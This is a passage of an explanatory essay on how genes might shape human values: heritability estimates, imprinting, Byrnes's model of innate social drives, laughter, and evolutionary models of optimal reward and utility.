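Miller also cited a review of twin studies in which the average heritability of 17,804 traits was 49%. *Heritability* is the proportion of the variation in a trait, within a population, that genetic differences account for. Miller argued that if values are also substantially heritable, they can't be inaccessible to the genome.

*Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* explains how the usual twin method divides variation into three parts. *A* is genetic, *C* comes from surroundings that make twins alike, and *E* comes from everything that makes identical twins differ, including errors of measurement. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary. The expected correlations between twins are therefore

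identical twins: *A* + *C*

fraternal twins: ½*A* + *C*.

Doubling the difference between the two correlations gives *A*. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.3, the heritability is 40%.

Values and related traits often have heritabilities in this range. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a study of young adult twins, reports heritabilities of 53% for concern about the environment, 50% for taking risks and 51% for media use, with an average of 34% across all the traits and outcomes it measured. *Added Value Measures in Education Show Genetic as Well as Environmental Influence* (Haworth, Asbury and colleagues, 2011) reports that school achievement was about 50% heritable in 4,000 pairs of 12-year-old twins.

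These figures are strong evidence that genes substantially affect values, which Turner and Pope do not deny. Pope's rough guess was that genes explain half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. The disagreement is about how genes affect values, which heritability doesn't measure. Genes certainly specify feet, yet the number of feet a person has is almost entirely *not* heritable, because most people who lack a foot lost it in an accident. Conversely, media use is about half heritable, although no genome could contain a description of television. Haworth and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that children partly create their own educational experiences, according to their genetic tendencies.

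### How genes can shift a value without referring to it

Suppose that people go on outings to unfamiliar places, and that eight outings in ten are pleasant and two are frightening. A pleasant outing gives a reward of 1. A frightening one gives −1 to half the population and −3 to the other half, who have inherited a more sensitive alarm circuit. Everyone comes to value such outings at the average reward they have received from them. In the long run, the calm half will value them at

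0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6,

and the sensitive half at

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

The genetic difference puts each half 0.2 away from the overall average of 0.4, which is a variance of 0.2², or 0.04. Luck also makes people differ, because some have more bad outings than others. The reward from a single outing has a variance of 0.64 for the calm half and 2.56 for the sensitive half, or 1.6 on average. After *n* outings, luck therefore contributes a variance of 1.6/*n*, and the heritability of the learned value is

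0.04 / (0.04 + 1.6/*n*).

| Outings so far | Variance from genes | Variance from luck | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 50% |
| 160 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 80% |

A twin study of this population would find that love of travel is substantially heritable, even though the only relevant genes adjust an alarm circuit. The same genes would also reduce how much people value motorbikes, public speaking and anything else that is sometimes frightening.

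Miller also noted that heritability often increases with age, and that for intelligence it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He thought this contradicted Turner and Pope, because if genes only set up a few reward circuits before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates. Byrnes expects their influence to grow, because people need time to find the ways of living that suit their innate rewards, so those with similar reward circuits should become more alike as they get older. In the example above, which uses invented numbers, heritability rises for a simpler reason, which is that good and bad luck average out.

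Some evidence suggests that temperament and values are connected in real people. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) gave people a score based on many genetic variants associated with neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions. They compared the scores with people's ratings of values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The association between score and values rose and fell smoothly around the whole circle.

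We would expect this pattern if the variants changed people's temperament, which then affected everything they learned to value. If a variant acted on one value alone, we might expect a single spike. But people who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbours highly too, whatever the reason, so even an effect on a single value could spread around the circle.

One commenter on Turner's essay proposed a better test: looking for a gene whose only effect is to change how its carriers think about seeking power. Such a gene would show that the genome can influence motives one concept at a time, even if indirectly. It would be hard to show that the gene had no other effects. Miller did not cite such a gene, and he acknowledged that no good studies had yet linked specific genetic variants to political, religious or moral values.

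## How innate signals attach motives to learned concepts

Genes that adjust an alarm circuit can make some people value travel more than others do, but it is harder to see how genes could make nearly everyone care about their reputation. Ilya Sutskever, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, raised this puzzle in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Evolution could easily make an animal want food with a particular smell, he said, because the genome only has to connect the sensor for that smell to the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that carries reward signals. But the body has no sensor for social standing. People have to infer it from remarks and glances on many occasions, which takes a large part of the brain. Sutskever was confident that the desire for social standing is innate, but he knew of no good hypothesis about how evolution had encoded it.

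He had wondered whether genes might attach reward to a fixed place in the cortex, but rejected the idea because children who lose half of their brain to surgery still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. This objection is weaker than it looks because the two halves grow as near mirror images, so genes that connected reward to a place in one half would probably do the same in the other. But a brain region would still be too imprecise a location to pick out a single concept.

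Other researchers had already proposed ways for genes to attach a motive to a concept without specifying where in the brain the concept is. In each proposal, an innate signal occurs together with the concept during learning, so the brain connects the two.

### Imprinting and proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, made one such proposal, *proxy matching*, in a reply to Turner. Genes build a crude detector for something that usually accompanies the target. While the brain is still learning, the detector's signal singles out whichever learned circuit tends to be active at the same time, and that circuit gradually takes over the detector's role. The detector can be far simpler than the concept because it only has to match the right concept better than the others the brain is forming at that age.

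Cannell's main example is the way a newly hatched chick comes to follow its mother, although its genes can't describe that particular hen:

1. An inborn circuit responds to something like a large moving object that stays nearby.
2. In a normal nest this object is nearly always the mother, so the circuit is active mostly when the chick is looking at her.
3. Meanwhile, the learning part of the chick's brain forms a detailed representation of her.
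4. The urge to follow shifts from the crude circuit to this representation.
5. From then on, the chick follows only its mother or a very good imitation of her.

The errors that young birds make are good evidence for a crude detector. If the large moving object in a bird's first days is a person, the bird follows that person, as Konrad Lorenz's goslings followed him. Birds have even imprinted on gliders. A genome that contained a detailed picture of the mother should not produce such mistakes. After the imprinting period, the bird is much harder to fool, which suggests that a more precise mechanism has taken over. It is less clear what happens as the bird grows up. In the discussion of *Intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Byrnes guesses that an adolescent goose might switch to some other mechanism, such as a liking for geese it knows well, but he stresses that he knows little about geese.

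Human babies also seem to have a detector that works before they have learned much. In the first hour after birth, they turn their eyes and heads further to follow a simple drawing of a face than to follow the same features scrambled. The psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 that this inborn preference keeps faces in view so that a separate learning system can learn from them. The preference is only for looking at faces, and does not by itself make babies want people's good opinion.

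A crude detector can lead to more abstract concepts if each concept helps the brain to learn the next. Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman showed this in 2012 with a computer model that Asterisk describes. The model started by detecting events in which one object makes another move. Hands often cause such events, so the model used the events as labels for learning what hands look like. Then, using a built-in face detector, it worked out which way people were looking by assuming that eyes tend to point towards hands. Knowing where a parent is looking helps a child to attend to the same thing, and so to imitate the parent and perhaps to understand other minds. The model shows that a simple motion cue is enough to start this chain. It does not show that infants learn the same way, and it learned concepts rather than motives.

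Turner did not dispute that imprinting works roughly like this, but he doubted that it answered his argument, because a chick can see a hen, which makes it easy for genes to encode a reference to her. He asked what proxy could pick out the thought that somebody is cheating, and found every candidate he considered implausible.

Cannell explains jealousy in two steps. First, inborn responses to faces and bodies attach attraction to a particular person. Then signs of interest that genes can plausibly detect, such as smiles, touches and long looks, accompany the learned idea that this person is attracted to someone else. He thinks this also explains why people lose their temper with inanimate objects but are seldom jealous of them, since objects don't smile or touch anyone. People seldom feel attracted to those they grew up with, he suggests, because an inborn circuit uses childhood familiarity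 as a proxy for kinship. This proxy can fail when close relatives grow up apart. These explanations fit the known facts, but Cannell devised them after those facts were known, so they need independent tests.

### Predicting innate reactions

Byrnes's model shows in more detail how an innate signal could become attached to a learned concept. Its steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem at the base of the brain, does some sensory processing of its own. For example, the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that receives signals from the eyes, quickly detects certain patterns of movement, including threatening ones. Such detectors would explain why the sight of a scuttling spider alarms people, but not why people are also alarmed to hear that there is a spider behind them. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes points out that if only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, we could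 end the unpleasantness by closing our eyes.

He proposes that the brain contains many small learning circuits, which he calls *thought assessors* or *short-term predictors*. Each receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and predicts one steering signal, such as the one that makes the heart race. If the prediction is wrong, the circuit changes the strengths of its incoming connections. Neurons that help to predict the signal end up strongly connected to it, wherever in the brain they are. The predictor for alarm therefore becomes strongly connected to the neurons that represent spiders, even though no gene specifies where those neurons are.

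A simple learning rule shows how this could work. Let *xᵢ* be 1 if concept *i* is active and 0 if it is not, and let *wᵢ* be the strength of its connection to the predictor. The prediction is

*p* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*.

If the real reaction has strength *r*, each active connection changes by half of the error, *r* − *p*. If the sight of a spider sets off alarm of strength 1, the first spider raises the spider concept's connection from 0 to 0.5, the second to 0.75 and the third to 0.875. A warning that a spider is behind the sofa now activates the concept and produces a prediction of 0.875. In Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem can treat this prediction as if it were the real reaction and set off actual alarm.

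The rule needs two additions. No detector fires when a person thinks about an absent spider, so if the predictor also learned from such thoughts, three of them would weaken the connection to about 0.11 and the fear would fade. Byrnes therefore supposes that this kind of predictor learns only while a person is attending to what they can see. The second problem is that irrelevant thoughts may be active when a spider appears. If somebody were daydreaming about Taylor Swift when they saw their first spider, the connections for both Swift and spiders would rise to 0.5, and the next daydream about her would be half as alarming as a spider. Byrnes thinks the reflex that turns the eyes towards a spider also shifts attention to it, which ends the daydream before the predictor learns anything.

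### From tickling to wit

Laughter is Byrnes's most fully developed example. In *A Theory of Laughter*, he adopts the common view that laughter evolved as a signal of play. Young animals practise fighting and fleeing by playing, and a signal that a bite isn't serious reduces the risk of a real fight. He proposes that an innate circuit produces laughter when there is some evidence of danger and stronger evidence of safety.

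Rats seem to follow a similar rule. Young rats make ultrasonic chirps during rough play with one another. *Laughing Rats?* (Panksepp and Burgdorf, 2022), a reprint of a once controversial article, reports that tickling the rats by hand greatly increased the chirping, and that frightening them, for example with a sudden bright light, prevented it. A brain-imaging experiment suggests that the hypothalamus is also involved in people. When researchers tickled the soles of volunteers' feet, part of the hypothalamus was more active during involuntary laughter than when the volunteers stifled their laughter or laughed on request.

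The innate circuit can work on its own in a baby. A touch on a vulnerable place such as the neck is mildly alarming, and a familiar parent is evidence of safety. (Byrnes suggests that people can't tickle themselves for the same reason that their own voices don't startle them.) As the child grows, a predictor of the laughter signal learns what tends to come before it, such as wiggling fingers or a friend hiding behind a door. The child may then laugh before anyone touches them. Play is also enjoyable, so the child starts to want these games and ask for them.

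Once the child can talk, words can cause the mild alarm. Byrnes lists confusion, embarrassment, broken taboos and threats to status among its sources. Being teased by a friend can involve several of these, along with plenty of evidence that the friend means no harm. By adulthood, the predictor may respond to a witty remark about office politics, which depends on concepts that no gene could specify. Someone who crosses town to see a funny friend is pursuing a goal, and on this account that goal grew from the same circuit that made them laugh when tickled.

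The account fits the fact that most laughter has little to do with jokes. *Laughing, Tickling, and the Evolution of Speech and Self* describes laughter as a social play vocalisation that people seldom make when alone. The psychologist Robert Provine had assistants listen to people in public places, and they judged only 10% to 20% of the comments just before a laugh to be even remotely humorous. A typical comment was "I'll see you guys later!"

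But we can find a little surprise or embarrassment in almost any remark, so it is hard to think of a laugh that the rule could not explain. Byrnes admits that critics could fairly call his theory unfalsifiable. Finding the circuit would help answer that criticism. Asterisk reports that researchers have already found it in tickled rats, but Byrnes says that he can't identify the neurons and suspects that nobody has studied them yet.

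### Hunger, salt and older circuits

Kulveit thinks Turner's problem arises only if we imagine evolution adding goals to a brain that has none. Organisms without neurons find food and avoid danger, so genes could already build circuits that regulate the body towards certain states. When more complex brains evolved, the new tissue received signals from these older circuits. People feel some of these signals as hunger or a pounding heart, and this sense of the body's condition is called *interoception*.

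In Kulveit's proposal, genes specify most goals in terms of such signals. For example, genes set a target for hunger, and the brain learns what brings hunger back to that target. The brain also learns to predict the signals. A person who sees a stranger with a weapon feels the body's fear response, and a brain that has learned to predict this response can plan to avoid the situation. Learned concepts are connected to the older goals from the start, because the brain forms them partly to predict what the body will do. Kulveit's version therefore doesn't need Byrnes's separate predictors to translate between concepts and innate signals, although the two proposals have a lot in common.

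Turner agreed that his essay should have said more about these older circuits. But he asked what evidence shows that genes can reach *abstract* concepts through them, and he did not see how bodily signals would make it easier for genes to build in love for one's family.

In an experiment published in 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that whenever a certain lever appeared, a squirt of extremely salty water would follow in their mouths, and the rats learned to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it, even though they had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium.

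If the rats had learned only that the lever was bad, they would have needed new experience to change their minds. They must also have learned that it was paired with the taste of salt. An innate appetite, which they had never used before, then made that taste desirable. Both Byrnes and Kulveit can explain this. In Byrnes's account, one predictor learns to expect salt, and the steering subsystem combines its output with a signal of the body's need. The experiment is strong evidence that an innate signal can change the value of a learned cue without any new reward. It is less informative about abstract concepts, because salt has its own taste receptors and so resembles the smell that Sutskever found easy to explain.

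The third premise of the argument about motives, that genes can specify only reward circuits and learning biases, is therefore somewhat too narrow. Byrnes suggests that the brain may have hundreds or thousands of predictors, only some of which predict reward. Others predict goosebumps, crying or flight. The genome would have to specify the innate signals that train all of them.

### Caring what other people think

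In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes answers Sutskever's puzzle by proposing that predictors of bodily signals also detect what *other* people feel. Suppose Nina runs into Omar, a colleague, and he frowns.

1. Inborn detectors in Nina's brainstem respond to Omar's face and voice. They switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that means, roughly, "this is about a person". A predictor has also learned to switch it on when she merely thinks of someone.
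2. The signal briefly turns Nina's attention away from her own body. For a fraction of a second, her cortex represents the feeling that best fits what she is looking at, which is Omar's displeasure.
3. Another predictor learned long ago to recognise displeasure from Nina's own feelings. It now responds to Omar's. It learns only when she is attending to her own body, so it does not unlearn anything from these moments.
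4. Because the person signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the predictor's output as information about Omar and converts it into reward or punishment for Nina.

The last step depends on two further innate quantities. One places Omar on a scale from enemy to friend, and the other is Nina's arousal on noticing him, which reflects how much is at stake. Byrnes describes the relation in words and diagrams, but as a formula it would be roughly

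reward = *a* × *f* × *p*,

where *a* is arousal, *f* runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and *p* is the pleasure that the other person seems to feel, which is negative for displeasure. Suppose that Nina's boss and her neighbour are both mild friends, with *f* at 0.4, but that her arousal is 0.9 for the boss and 0.3 for the neighbour. A frown with *p* at −0.5 then gives −0.18 if it comes from the boss and −0.06 if it comes from the neighbour.

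So far the circuit explains why Nina wants her friends to be happy. To explain why she also wants them to think well of her, Byrnes proposes that the person signal is strongest when somebody makes eye contact, turns to face her or says "hey". At such moments, the other person is almost certainly thinking about her, so the feelings that her brain reads are often feelings *about Nina*. She therefore learns to want people to feel pleased when they think of her, without her genes having to encode a concept of reputation.

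*Social drives 1* sorts the results into four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is thinking about Nina | The other person is not thinking about Nina |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Approval*: she wants friends to like and admire her | *Sympathy*: she wants friends to be happy |
| Enemy | *Provocation*: she wants to pick fights with enemies | *Schadenfreude*: she wants enemies to suffer |

In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes argues that approval reward leads people to seek status, claim credit, avoid blame and follow norms. Their specific desires depend on whom they admire, so thirteen-year-olds copy the clothes of seventeen-year-olds but not those of forty-year-olds. Because a thought can trigger the predictors, just imagining a friend's admiration gives a faint reward, which Byrnes identifies with pride. He suspects that many people imagine such admiration thousands of times a day. This reward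 would also help explain why people often follow a rule even when nobody would ever find out if they broke it.

Like imprinting, this mechanism makes mistakes. People feel sorry for teddy bears, which look enough like people to set off the detectors. People can also ignore the suffering of others by looking away or by thinking of them as enemies.

Some researchers doubt that empathy needs a special circuit. Sutskever suggested in the same interview that it emerges because the brain models other people with the circuits it uses to model itself, since that is the most efficient way to do it. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* also treats empathy as a by-product of how brains learn to predict reward. Byrnes replies that such a by-product would not last. If Nina watches Omar eat chocolate, her brain may at first predict a sweet taste, but none arrives. After this happens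 enough times, the prediction should fade, just as the fear of spiders would if the predictor learned from spiders that weren't there. A lasting concern for others therefore needs a source of real reward. This is a good argument as long as the brain can easily tell Omar's chocolate from Nina's. If it represents both with mostly the same neurons, the confusion could last much longer.

### Evidence from birds, mice and flies

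Songbirds provide the clearest evidence that an innate mechanism can reward something learned. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song, then practises thousands of times until its own song matches. Asterisk reports that dopamine neurons in the bird's brain signal whether a note was closer to the tutor's version or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these signals, and it sings its current version. The tutor's song can't be in the bird's genes, so the genes must build a circuit that compares the bird's singing with a memory it acquired after hatching. However, songbirds have brain areas that specialise in song, and the memory probably forms in much the same place in every bird, an advantage that genes may not have with a concept such as "colleague".

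In one of the mouse brain cell atlases published in 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes's model leads us to expect this, because the steering subsystem's specialised innate circuits need many kinds of cell, whereas a learning system can repeat a few kinds many times. But these regions also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, which would require specialised cells even if Byrnes were wrong about motives.

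Catherine Dulac's laboratory found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mouse rejoins others. David Anderson's laboratory found another hypothalamic circuit that combines sexual drive with social contact to control mating. These circuits show that social motives in mice have innate foundations. But mice may recognise one another mostly by smell and touch, and genes can connect those senses to motives directly, without a learned concept.

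Even fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartments of the brain's main centre for learning associations. This supports Byrnes's claim that brains use many separate training signals instead of a single reward. None of these findings shows that a predictor in a human brain has connected an innate signal to an abstract concept.

### What remains untested

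Byrnes has little doubt about the innate detectors and the predictors, and feels fairly good about the role of attention, but he calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". The preprint version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), last revised in May 2026, still has "a sketch" in its title.

Nobody has found the neurons for the person signal or for the scale from enemy to friend. Byrnes guesses that the person signal is in the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus involved in social behaviour. He expects the friend and enemy signals to come from two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as the groups for hunger and fullness do. He suggests looking for the person signal by locating an inborn face detector, tracing where its output goes and studying each of those places.

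Behaviour alone is unlikely to settle the matter. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only if they are on friendly terms with it. This looks like sympathy reward, but Byrnes concedes that there is a simpler explanation. A happy rat might squeak in a way that other rats find rewarding.

One reader of *Social drives 1* also raised two cases that the formula does not obviously fit. The first comes from 1988 research by Abraham Tesser and colleagues, which found that being outperformed at something we care about threatens our self-image more when the other person is close to us. The formula implies that a friend's success should be pleasant. The second is that people can feel real compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. Byrnes replied to a similar question that someone can seem like a friend when we attend to one fact about them and like an enemy a moment later when we attend to another.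 Such switches could explain both cases, but without an independent way to measure them, they could be used to explain almost any result.

Another reader asked how approval could lead people to punish those who break harmless norms, such as rules about fashion. Punishing earns approval only if onlookers already see it as a sign of good values, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes suggested that people first get angry with anyone who makes life worse for them. Everyone then learns that anger reveals what a person cares about, and some people show anger to impress those who share their values. He said he had not yet worked out in detail how the first kind of anger turns a friend into an enemy.

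One of Byrnes's predictions is easier to test. He concludes that social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think. The steering subsystem has signals for pain and arousal but none for saxophones, so if Nina works out that Omar is looking at a saxophone, her innate circuits can't use this information. If people reacted innately to somebody's beliefs, regardless of that person's apparent feelings, that would be evidence against his account.

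## Why a reward for fitness itself can be a poor reward

If innate signals can make people want the approval of their colleagues, perhaps they could also have made people want descendants. The access limit may explain why they did not. But some computer experiments and economic models, none of which limits the size of the genome, suggest another explanation. An animal whose rewards tracked fitness itself might have left fewer descendants than one that liked food, sex and exploring.

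### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which rewards would give a learner the highest fitness. Their *optimal reward problem* starts with a learner whose method of learning is fixed and a set of environments in which it might find itself. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each situation the learner can be in. If *h* is the history of one life and *F*(*h*) is the fitness achieved in it, the optimal reward function is

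*r*\* = the *r* that makes the average of *F*(*h*) as high as possible,

where the average covers all the environments and all the luck a learner might have. The learner never uses *F*. It only learns to get more of *r*.

One candidate is a *fitness-based* reward, which an agent receives whenever its fitness increases, so that its rewards over a lifetime add up to its lifetime fitness. The optimal reward is the best of the candidates, so it must do at least as well as this one. Only experiments can show whether some other reward does better.

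### Thirst, boxes and worms

In the first experiment, each simulated animal lived for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 36 squares. Food was in one corner and water in another, and these corners varied between animals. Each meal satisfied the animal for one step and added one to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat, and after a drink it had a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. The animal learned by keeping a running estimate of how much reward would follow each action in each situation.

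Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which assigned different values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Many produced higher fitness than any fitness-based reward. The best gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, so a hungry animal gained 0.04 by quenching its thirst. All the reward functions that beat the fitness-based ones penalised thirst. When the penalty was too large, animals spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

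An animal with a fitness-based reward can still learn to drink, but it has to infer from its later meals that water made them possible. A penalty for thirst gives it feedback sooner.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe another experiment, in which the best reward encouraged something like play. Food was kept in two closed boxes and escaped unless the animal ate it in the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of the animal's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box less unpleasant than anything else a hungry animal could do. Animals with this reward spent the first half of their lives running between the empty boxes and opening them. When the food arrived, they immediately ate at nearly their full rate, whereas animals with a fitness-based reward had yet to learn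 that opening boxes leads to food.

In a third experiment, a bird lived for 10,000 steps in three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one of them, and the bird could see it only when standing on the same square. After the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird planned its route using what it had learned about the world, but it could not remember which corridors it had already checked.

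The candidate rewards here were mixtures of a reward for eating and a reward for novelty. If the bird had last taken the same action in the same place *c* steps earlier, the novelty reward was 1 − 1/*c*. An immediate repeat earned no novelty reward, and a repeat after ten steps earned 0.9.

| Reward | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only (fitness-based) | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
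| Best mixture, with weights of 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty | 408.7 |

The bird with the fitness-based reward did worse than one that moved at random. It expected to find food where it had found food before, so it got stuck. The bird that liked novelty kept moving through the corridors, even though its expectations about food were just as bad.

These experiments show that a reward can increase fitness by differing from fitness, but they don't show that evolution would find such a reward. The researchers did the searching, and they included novelty among the candidates because they expected it to help. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated the evolution of creatures that inherited both behaviour and a way of evaluating situations. Singh and colleagues point out that evolution in that simulation shaped the equivalent of learned values (estimates of how much reward a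 situation will lead to) rather than the underlying rewards.

The experiments may also overstate how well fitness-based rewards work. Fitness in these worlds is the number of meals eaten, and the animal notices each meal immediately, whereas a real animal's fitness depends on descendants who may not be born for years.

### Removing the learner's limits

A fitness-based reward does badly in these experiments because the learners have limits. Singh and colleagues note that a simple reward for fitness would lead an animal to the best possible behaviour if it had a suitable learning method and could learn for long enough in an unchanging world.

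In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this idea by varying how far ahead the bird could plan. They used the same corridors but let the bird see the worm, which was never more than eight steps away. If a bird can plan only three steps ahead and the worm is six steps away, none of its plans reaches the worm, so a bird rewarded only for eating chooses among them at random. A reward for novelty makes it search the corridors more systematically.

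When the bird could not plan at all, it moved at random whatever its reward. When it could plan eight or more steps ahead, the reward for eating was already optimal, so adding a reward for novelty could not help. Between these extremes, the best mixture of the two rewards helped a lot, sometimes at least as much as letting the bird plan two steps further ahead.

Sorg and colleagues also found that a better reward could make up for much, but not all, of the bird's missing memory. When the worm was invisible again, a bird with the best mixture found about 0.075 worms per step, compared with 0.115 for a bird that could also keep track of where it had looked.

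In another experiment, the bird could not distinguish two squares inside a dark room. When rewarded only for eating, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting to come out sometimes on the other. The best reward discouraged it from going where its predictions often failed, so it took the long way round and found more than six times as many worms. The same reward more than doubled the bird's food in a different world, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm. This is encouraging for an evolutionary explanation, because selection can only favour rewards that work across many lives in different surroundings.

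Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner with no limits would always do best if its reward were the designer's own goal. If so, fitness should become a better reward as animals get better at planning and learning. Their experiments support this for planning in one small world, but they have not proved it in general.

### Too few offspring to learn from

Economists have studied a similar question using *utility*, a measure of how much an individual values an outcome when choosing what to do. Utility guides choices directly, so it is closer to a motive than to a reward.

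Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, first asks why animals should value outcomes at all, when selection could have built in the right response to each situation. One reason is that values take less information to specify. Listing the better choice for every pair of 100 foods takes 4,950 entries, but giving each food a value takes only 100. Another is that an animal that values food can learn new ways to get it.

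*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) makes the second reason precise. An individual chooses many times between two options whose payoffs it doesn't know at first. If it values each payoff by how many offspring that payoff produces on average, it can do as well as possible by following a simple rule of thumb. Any rule that does as well as possible, whatever the payoffs are, must also act as if it contained these values.

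But why should the individual value food and not simply see which option gives it more offspring? Robson's answer is that no individual has enough offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B has these probabilities the other way round. An individual tries each option once and then commits to the one that produced more, tossing a coin if they tie. It chooses A with probability

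(2/3 × 2/3) + ½ × (2 × 1/3 × 2/3) = 2/3,

so it makes the wrong choice one time in three. Even if it could try each option five times, it would still be wrong about one time in seven, and by then it would have had 15 offspring on average.

Selection does not have this problem, because it acts on the results of many lives. Individuals born with a preference for A have 5/3 offspring on average, and those born with a preference for B have 4/3. If the two kinds start equally common, those that prefer A will outnumber the others by 87 to one after 20 generations. As with any innate preference, this works only if A remains the better option.

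Offspring also come too late to guide learning. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* points out that fitness is determined over a longer time than the decision-maker's life. A parent can't wait to count grandchildren before deciding how to feed a baby, but hunger and fullness provide information within hours.

### Feelings with a limited range

A reward also has to make the difference between good and bad choices large enough to notice. Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, assume that happiness has a fixed minimum and maximum (say, 0 and 1), and that an individual can't distinguish two choices if their expected happiness is too similar. They ask how happiness should depend on success under these assumptions.

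Suppose a forager can take one of two routes, which yield 10 and 11 kilograms of fruit on average, and cannot notice differences in expected happiness smaller than 0.05. If happiness rises steadily from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 50 kilograms, the routes differ by only 0.02, so the forager cannot tell which is better. Now suppose happiness is 0 below 10.5 kilograms and 1 above it. If the amount of fruit varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, the better route gives an expected happiness of 0.60 and the worse one 0.40, so the forager can easily tell them apart.

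Rayo and Becker prove that a sudden step of this kind is the best design under their assumptions. As the smallest noticeable difference shrinks, the best place for the step approaches the average yield of the best available choice. The step therefore has to move when conditions change. Rayo and Becker use this to explain why people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with their neighbours, because a person's own past success and the success of others both indicate how much that person could achieve.

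The same reasoning counts against happiness that simply rises with the number of one's children. If happiness ran from 0 for no children to 1 for ten, a meal that increased the expected number of children by 0.001 would increase happiness by only 0.0001. Happiness that responds to meals can vary over the whole range every day. But Rayo and Becker don't derive a desire for food from their model. They assume that success means things like wealth, health and sex, and explain only how feelings should respond to it.

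### Mistaken beliefs about what leads to fitness

Even an animal that wanted only to reproduce would have to predict which actions would help. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that if its predictions are faulty, it can do better by valuing some of the means to reproduction directly.

In their model, an individual decides whether to accept an opportunity, such as some food. If it accepts, it succeeds with probability *p*, where success might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. If it refuses, it succeeds with probability *q*. It does not know these probabilities, but it estimates them from what it observes. Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, and accepting adds a utility of *y* whatever happens next. The individual therefore accepts if

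*y* + (its estimate of *p*) > (its estimate of *q*).

If the estimates are as good as the evidence allows, the best value of *y* is zero. The individual should then care only about success, because enjoying the food for its own sake would distort its choices. If the estimates are worse than that, the best *y* corrects the individual's error in close decisions.

Samuelson and Swinkels give an example in which the individual judges *p* perfectly but has no idea of *q*. The true *q* is always 1/3, while *p* and the individual's estimate of *q* are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best *y* is then 1/3. Suppose eating some berries would give an animal a 50% chance of success, but it wrongly thinks refusing them would give it 60%. If it cares only about success, it refuses them and has a 33% chance. If it also likes berries with a strength of 1/3, it compares 0.83 (0.5 + 1/3)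 with 0.6 and eats them.

| What the animal values | Chance of success, averaged over all cases |
|---|---|
| Success only | 50.0% |
| Success, plus 1/3 for eating | 52.5% |
| Success only, with perfect knowledge of *q* | 55.6% |

Liking the food recovers nearly half of what the animal loses through ignorance. It sometimes makes the animal eat when it should not, but more often it keeps the animal from refusing food it should eat.

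The best liking for an action is the one that corrects wrong decisions about whether to take it, so it does not simply reflect the action's value or how much the individual underestimates that value on average. Suppose that when an animal estimates the benefit of eating as *t*, the true benefit averages 0.1 + 0.5*t*. When it estimates 0.6, the true benefit averages 0.4, so it is too optimistic. But when it estimates −0.1, the true benefit averages 0.05, so it is wrong to refuse the food. Adding a liking of 0.2 to its estimate corrects these refusals, even if the animal is too optimistic most of the time.

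This may also explain temptation. An early hunter might have judged the dangers of a particular hunt quite well, but had little evidence about whether a famine was coming. The hunter would do best to trust their own judgement about whether to hunt, but should seldom refuse meat already in front of them. Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection could achieve this by making it unpleasant to leave visible food uneaten. They compare this to how people find cashews hard to resist on the table but easy to leave in the pantry.

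The model assumes that selection can't give the individual accurate beliefs for every situation, though it doesn't limit genome size. Samuelson and Swinkels calculate that if selection could do this, an individual that cared only about its expected number of descendants would do strictly better. They defend the assumption by comparing a taste for carrots with knowledge of vitamin A. Small mutations can make a carrot taste slightly better, and selection will keep those that help, however complicated the reason they help. To build in an understanding of nutrition, selection would have to find a great many changes to the brain by trial and error.

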